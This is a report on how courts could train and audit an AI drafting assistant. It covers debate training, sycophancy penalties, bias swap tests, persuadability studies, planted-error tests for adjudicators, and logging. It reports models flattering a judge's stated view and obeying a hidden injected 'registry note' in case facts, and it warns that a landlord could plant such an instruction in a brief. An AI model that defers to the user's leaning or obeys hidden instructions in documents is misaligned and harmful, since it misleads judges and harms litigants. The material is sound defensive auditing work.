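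In debate training, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each earns a reward when the judge chooses its side. This still rewards approval, but it also gives an opponent a reason to expose mistakes. The opponent would point out that Draft B ignores the landlord's duty to prove the damage, and the judge's approval of the draft would probably fall.

Recchia and colleagues note that debate works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive than false ones. They cite Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who trained models to debate instead of just instructing them to. Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with simpler methods, the strongest of which gave the judge a separate argument for each answer. This resembles giving an adjudicator competing drafts. Recchia and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that when judges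 heard only one adviser, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, stronger advisers made them less accurate. That is a reason to keep an opposing debater when a court uses a model trained to persuade.

Debate helps less with discretionary decisions. When several deductions for wear would be lawful, there is no single correct answer, so the reward goes to whichever copy argues better. Debate also doesn't help find a document that both copies have overlooked.

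**Ignoring the judge's leaning.** To discourage sycophancy, a developer could give the model the same file several times, changing only the view that the judge states, and subtract points if the analysis changes:

reward = quality − λ × change

Here, quality is a panel's score for the analysis, change is how far the analysis moves, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model rates how strongly the apology supports the landlord, giving 8 out of 10 when the judge favours the landlord and 3 when she favours the tenant. With λ at 0.5, it loses 2.5 points. A model that gives the same rating both times loses nothing, however wrong the rating is. Training therefore also needs a good measure of quality, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by being consistently wrong or vague.

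The developer also has to separate a judge's leaning from the information she provides. If the judge writes that the tenant admitted the stain at the hearing, the analysis should change. When the judge decides first, the draft also has to follow her result, so the penalty should apply only to the assistant's separate account of which reasons the file supports.

### Where the right answers would come from

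All these methods except debate need someone to establish right answers, or at least to judge quality. Past judgments are the easiest source of answers to obtain, but a model trained to reproduce them will reproduce their mistakes. A model trained on the Los Angeles default judgments would receive full reward for granting even those the auditors would have refused.

The alternative is to decide old files again with more care. Wen and colleagues used a dataset of story questions whose correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. The researchers consider this kind of checking too expensive for large-scale training. If three judges each spent an hour per file on 1,000 deposit files, that would take 3,000 hours, nearly two years' work for one judge. The court might reserve that effort for questions on which the first two judges disagree.

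Whoever chooses the panel decides what the model will treat as correct. A court worried about outside control should therefore not leave the labelling to its vendor.

For hard cases, more checking may only confirm that good judges disagree. Suppose six out of ten would treat the apology as an admission and four would not. Training on the majority label would teach the model that the apology is an admission, with no sign of the disagreement. The developer could instead ask the model for the probability that a judge would call it an admission, and penalise the model by the square of its error against each judge's answer. If it reports 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 100%, the average penalty is 0.40. The model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the real split. The assistant could then use that split as a signal to write two drafts.

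Such incentives are easy to get wrong. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators who claimed complete confidence $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, and paid $2 for answering "unsure". An evaluator with no idea could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 more than by admitting she was unsure. The researchers did this deliberately to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A court that gave higher marks to decisive drafts would give its assistant the same incentive to claim certainty.

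The panel should not supply a figure for the deduction for wear. If it marked only whether the award was lawful and well reasoned, the model would earn the same reward for a sound 350 as for a sound 450, and training would not lead it to push every judge towards one number.

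## How the behaviour could be audited

Training can fail to produce the intended behaviour, so a court has to check how the finished assistant behaves. It also has to check how adjudicators use it. A slight bias towards landlords may do little harm if adjudicators correct it, but even an assistant that treats landlords and tenants alike can cause wrong decisions if they sign drafts containing its occasional mistakes.

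Testing the assistant alone is easy, because software can run the deposit file a thousand times overnight. Testing adjudicators takes up their time and means measuring how they work, which many of them will resist for good reasons.

### Changing one detail

In most tests of the assistant alone, the auditor changes something that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result changes. For competing drafts, the auditor compares their quality instead.

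| Test | Input | Change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | The deposit file | None | How often the result differs between runs |
| Name swap | The deposit file | The parties' names, throughout | How often the result changes, and in whose favour |
| Order swap | Both sides' arguments | Which side comes first | How often the result changes |
| Stated leaning | A question about the apology | The judge favours the landlord, the tenant or neither | How far the analysis moves towards her view |
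| Blind scoring | Competing drafts | Raters don't know which result the court reached | Whether one side's drafts score higher across many files |

The repeat run gives a baseline for the three swaps below it. If the assistant recommends "repay 1,500" in 90 of 100 identical runs and "repay 600" in the other ten, two runs will disagree about 18% of the time even when the file is unchanged. A name swap that changes the result in 18% of pairs is therefore no evidence of bias.

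A model can give the same answer each time it is asked and still be influenced by something irrelevant. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small models judged which of two answers was better. Repeating 100 of these comparisons with the answers in the same order changed none of the models' choices, but reversing the order changed between 19 and 47 choices for each model.

An audit that swaps names needs a control for the name change itself. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in AI for emergency departments, changed patients' names and genders together, and also replaced some names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If the second swap changes results almost as often as the first, the model is probably reacting to any new name rather than to gender. The study left out complaints such as pregnancy, where changing the gender would make no medical sense. A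 court would similarly leave out claims in which a party's sex affects the law.

The name-swap test of the Los Angeles default-judgment tool compared its accuracy across groups, but accuracy can be equal even when the errors favour one group and disadvantage another. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) therefore separates inconsistency, where changing a label changes the sentence, from bias, where the changes consistently favour one group. It also checks whether a model's sentences are further from real judges' sentences for some groups than for others. This check uses past sentences as the standard, so it would miss a bias that the judges shared.

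### Victims and prestigious companies

Irrelevant details other than names can also affect a model's judgements. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 on short invented cases, changing one detail at a time and running each version ten times. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student acts the same way in both versions, yet every model rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People in an earlier experiment raised their ratings by about 0.5.

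Prestige also affected the models. In a job-discrimination claim, they awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with about 3 times in research on people. Whether an expert witness was from Yale or Ohio State made far less difference to the models than it had to people. The human figures come from separate studies of different cases, so these comparisons are rough.

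Ten runs were also too few for such unstable answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination claim ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A tester also has to decide first which facts should be irrelevant, since some legal systems let a defendant's wealth affect punitive damages. That decision is easier in the deposit case, where the court could add a sentence saying that burglars robbed the tenant the year before and check whether she gets more of her deposit back.

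### When the better advocate wins

An assistant should respond to good arguments without siding with whoever writes better. In a tenancy dispute, for example, the landlord may have a lawyer while the tenant writes her own letters.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could plainly disagree about the answer. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or model settings then decided the cases. Each trial used arguments from two different advocates and assigned them to the two sides at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

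persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the same advocate always wins.

All 20 models were persuadable. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was deciding. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

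Some of this is appropriate, because a better argument may contain a point that the other side missed. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without the summary in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins. There are also no comparable figures for human judges. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that testing whether judges are more or less persuadable would mean experimenting on them.

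A low persuadability score can make a model look independent when it is deciding at random, because random decisions favour neither advocate. GPT-5-nano, set to reason as little as possible, had the lowest average score, but reversing the order of the parties changed its decision 58% of the time, more often than if it had tossed a coin. The same test changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's decision 11% of the time. A court should always read a persuadability score alongside the result of this order test.

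The same study shows why a test for sycophancy has to copy the conversation that judges will have with the assistant. The researchers had each model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the argument. When the conversation also contained its own first answer, so that the argument read as a user's objection, it changed its decision 55% of the time. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. These models are about a year old, and a court would need to run the test on its own model.

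### Testing whether the cited reasons matter

A draft may cite the right rule without the result depending on it. An auditor can test for this by changing the rule. If the assistant recommends full repayment because the landlord must prove who burned the worktop, the auditor can supply a statute that instead requires the tenant to prove they didn't burn it. The recommendation on the worktop should then change.

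Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a test of this kind on models that anyone can download. They gave the models facts from human-rights cases and asked whether the right to private life had been violated, then asked about the ban on torture instead. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing the law changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so wording probably explains part of the apparent sensitivity to law. The right answer to both questions is sometimes the same, so even a perfect model would not change its verdict in every case. The tests used only 30 cases per model, and the models were much smaller than the best current ones.

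Sadhu and colleagues also hid a false "registry note" in the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. Between 73% and 96% of the verdicts were findings of a violation, though some would have been the same without the note. A landlord could hide a similar instruction in his brief, so the audit should include one.

Auditors can also plant ordinary mistakes in a brief. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acting as judges adopted an error planted in court material in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. They openly corrected it in 9%, which rose to 25% when their instructions spelled out the duty. For Claude Opus 5, the correction rate rose from 53% to 84%. A judge would want to know that a landlord's lawyer had misquoted the lease, even if the draft didn't repeat the mistake. The models may also have recognised the cases instead of checking the record, so a court should test with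 files that were never published.

### Scoring competing drafts

Raters can be blind to the result the court reached and to which result the assistant ranked higher, but not to which side a draft favours, since that is clear from reading it. Each rater would get one draft and score it on specific points, such as whether it uses the side's best evidence and answers the other side's best argument. The court would choose files on which experienced adjudicators split about evenly. Otherwise, drafts favouring tenants might score higher because the tenants had better cases.

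One pair of raters will not be enough. In the persuadability study, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, with both arguments in a pair supporting the same side, and picked the more convincing one. They agreed on 100 pairs, when about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. Averaging over many files helps. If the tenant's draft scored higher in 61 or more of 100 files, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

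A second model could do the scoring far more cheaply. If it compares drafts directly, the court should show it each pair in both orders and discard any preference that changes with the order.

### Planting errors for adjudicators to find

None of this shows what adjudicators do with the drafts. The court can check that with a planted-error test, in which it gives adjudicators drafts containing known mistakes and counts how many they catch.

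Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, identifies the two rates that matter: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A court needs to measure both, because an adjudicator who rejects every draft would have a perfect catch rate. Williams also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. In the deposit case, a draft might misstate the carpet invoice, and anyone who opens the invoice will see the error. If the draft leaves out the landlord's earlier complaint about a stain, there is nothing in the text for the reader to check. The court should plant both kinds of error and report their catch rates separately, since a good overall rate could come entirely from catching wrong figures and fake citations.

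Like the experiment with full drafts, the test must use closed or practice files, never live cases, because even a supervisor watching for wrong orders could fail to stop one in time.

Some adjudicators should decide the same files without a draft, as a comparison group. Suppose 90% of them get the burden of proof right, compared with 60% of adjudicators given a draft that gets it wrong. The draft would then have misled about 30 in every 100 adjudicators. Without the comparison group, the court would attribute all 40 errors in every 100 decisions to the draft.

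To compare two groups, such as adjudicators who see one draft and adjudicators who decide first, the court needs enough planted errors to tell their catch rates apart. For rates of 80% and 60%, the number in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. About 80 planted drafts per group are therefore enough. Distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 70% would take about 290 per group.

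To keep flawed drafts rare, 40 adjudicators could each review 20 drafts, two of them flawed. At ten minutes a draft, each adjudicator would need a little over three hours. The court should add a few adjudicators because each one gives two answers on flawed drafts. The adjudicators will probably still catch more mistakes than in their daily work.

### Why high agreement proves little

Courts will be tempted to use numbers that the software collects anyway. The most obvious is how often adjudicators depart from the recommendation. Here are two invented courts, each with 1,000 drafts, where adjudicators sign every correct draft and change every wrong one they catch:

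| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 950 | 800 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 40 of 50 | 40 of 200 |
| Drafts followed | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 160 |

Both courts follow 96% of drafts, but Court B makes 16 times as many wrong decisions. As Williams says of a similar measure, high acceptance may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. To tell the courts apart, an auditor has to find out how many drafts were right, for instance by having a panel re-decide a random sample of closed files.

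The share of draft text kept in the signed decision has the same weakness, and it also depends on how tedious editing is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An adjudicator could also rewrite every sentence in her own style without changing a bad result.

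The time an adjudicator takes to sign a draft is more useful at the extremes. Nobody reads a 3,000-word draft in 20 seconds, so a signature that quick shows that the adjudicator did not review it. That doesn't show over-reliance, because the draft may have been right. A gap of 40 minutes may mean that the adjudicator studied the draft carefully or took a phone call.

Appeals are as poor a guide in auditing as they are in training, partly because some losing parties can't afford to appeal. Auditors could also look for AI-written text. In the Pakistani trial, Mehmood and colleagues ran judges' opinions through software that detects such text and found more of it in the opinions of judges who had the tool. This confirms that judges used the tool for writing, but not that it determined any of the results.

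These signals are most useful for deciding what to investigate. If adjudicators depart from the assistant's drafts half as often in the month after an update, the court should rerun its tests, because it can't tell from the departure rate alone whether the assistant has improved or the adjudicators have stopped checking.

### What the court must record

When litigants asked a US federal judge how errors had got into an order he later withdrew, he blamed "clerical errors" and refused to explain further, according to the ABA Journal. The finished text seldom shows how such errors arose. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, argues that AI-detection software is notoriously inaccurate and that the best evidence comes from the drafting process, such as draft histories and prompt logs.

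For each file, a useful log would contain at least:

- the exact model version, its settings and its standing instructions;
- the documents the assistant received and the passages it retrieved;
- everything the adjudicator asked and everything the assistant showed her, with times;
- the time she first recorded a result, her later changes, and the time she signed.

Timestamps matter most when the adjudicator is supposed to decide before the assistant drafts. If the log shows the summary at 10:02, "repay 600" in her own words at 10:14, and the first draft at 10:15, she has good evidence that the assistant's draft did not supply her figure. If the court kept only the final draft, nobody could tell where the figure came from. The log should also include the summary, because the summary could have hinted at a result before she wrote anything.

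Auditors need to record the exact version of the model they test because, as Williams notes, a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. If the vendor can alter the model without telling the court, last month's audit may not describe the assistant now in use. Williams also says that testers who see only a tool's outputs will miss some faults, so the tool's real failure rate may be higher than the one they measure.

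Rules on auditing are still limited. The New York State Unified Court System's policy, set out in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), limits staff to approved tools and requires them to review all AI output thoroughly, but it does not require logging or auditing. The EU AI Act will require logs for most court assistants.

### Who may audit a judge

A log can protect an adjudicator from a false accusation, but it can also expose her to pressure. New York's preferred chatbot keeps prompts and replies, and Lebovits warns judges that the court administration may retrieve them for purposes including discipline. He advises treating prompts as institutional records, not private notes. A judge who takes that advice may stop asking the assistant to attack her own reasoning, because the question could later look like doubt or ignorance. The court would then lose one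 of the more valuable uses of the tool. Logs could also be used to set targets. If a court president circulates average signing times, slow judges will feel watched, and the slowest may be those who take the most care.

Testing the assistant alone avoids these problems because it doesn't involve any judge's conduct. An article in Lawfare calls for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges and staff can compare leading models and study their failures. Outsiders could run the swap tests there, and the court could publish the results. The vendor should not choose the test files or mark the answers.

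The judiciary is the natural auditor for tests of adjudicators because it already holds the files and does not answer to a ministry. But a court that has paid for an assistant has a reason to report that it works, and senior judges may influence their colleagues' careers. A reasonable compromise would be to follow the Pakistani trial, which the judiciary's academy ran with outside researchers. Every participating judge gave informed consent, and ethics committees at two universities approved the trial. A planted-error test could be run the same way as part of judicial training, with each judge's score shown only to her and the group's score shared with others.

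Outside researchers working on pooled data are harder for a court to pressure, and they can find patterns that courts would rather not look for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the cases had been assigned at random. Court-wide averages would have hidden these differences, and they would also hide the effect of an assistant that made lenient judges more lenient and strict judges stricter. Researchers therefore need to know which decisions came from the same judge, but a code can replace the judge's name. In a court with three judges, local lawyers will quickly work out who each code refers to, so small courts would have to pool their data with others.

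France is stricter. Its justice reform law of March 2019 bans reusing the identities of judges and registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead people to pressure them or litigants to seek out a favourable court. Both fears are realistic, particularly if a large landlord could buy a list of the adjudicators who most often sign drafts in landlords' favour.

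The ban also stops a newspaper or a tenants' group from showing that a particular judge signs whatever the assistant proposes. That leaves the judge's colleagues to discover it, and they may not want to. The ban concerns the reuse of published decisions, so it probably doesn't prevent a court from examining its own logs, and a study that never uses judges' identities seems to fall outside it. A court elsewhere could get most of the protection without criminal penalties by giving researchers coded data under a contract that forbids them to identify anyone. It would still need a way to act on an individual case. A litigant with specific grounds to believe that nobody read her file could ask an independent judge to inspect only the log for that file.
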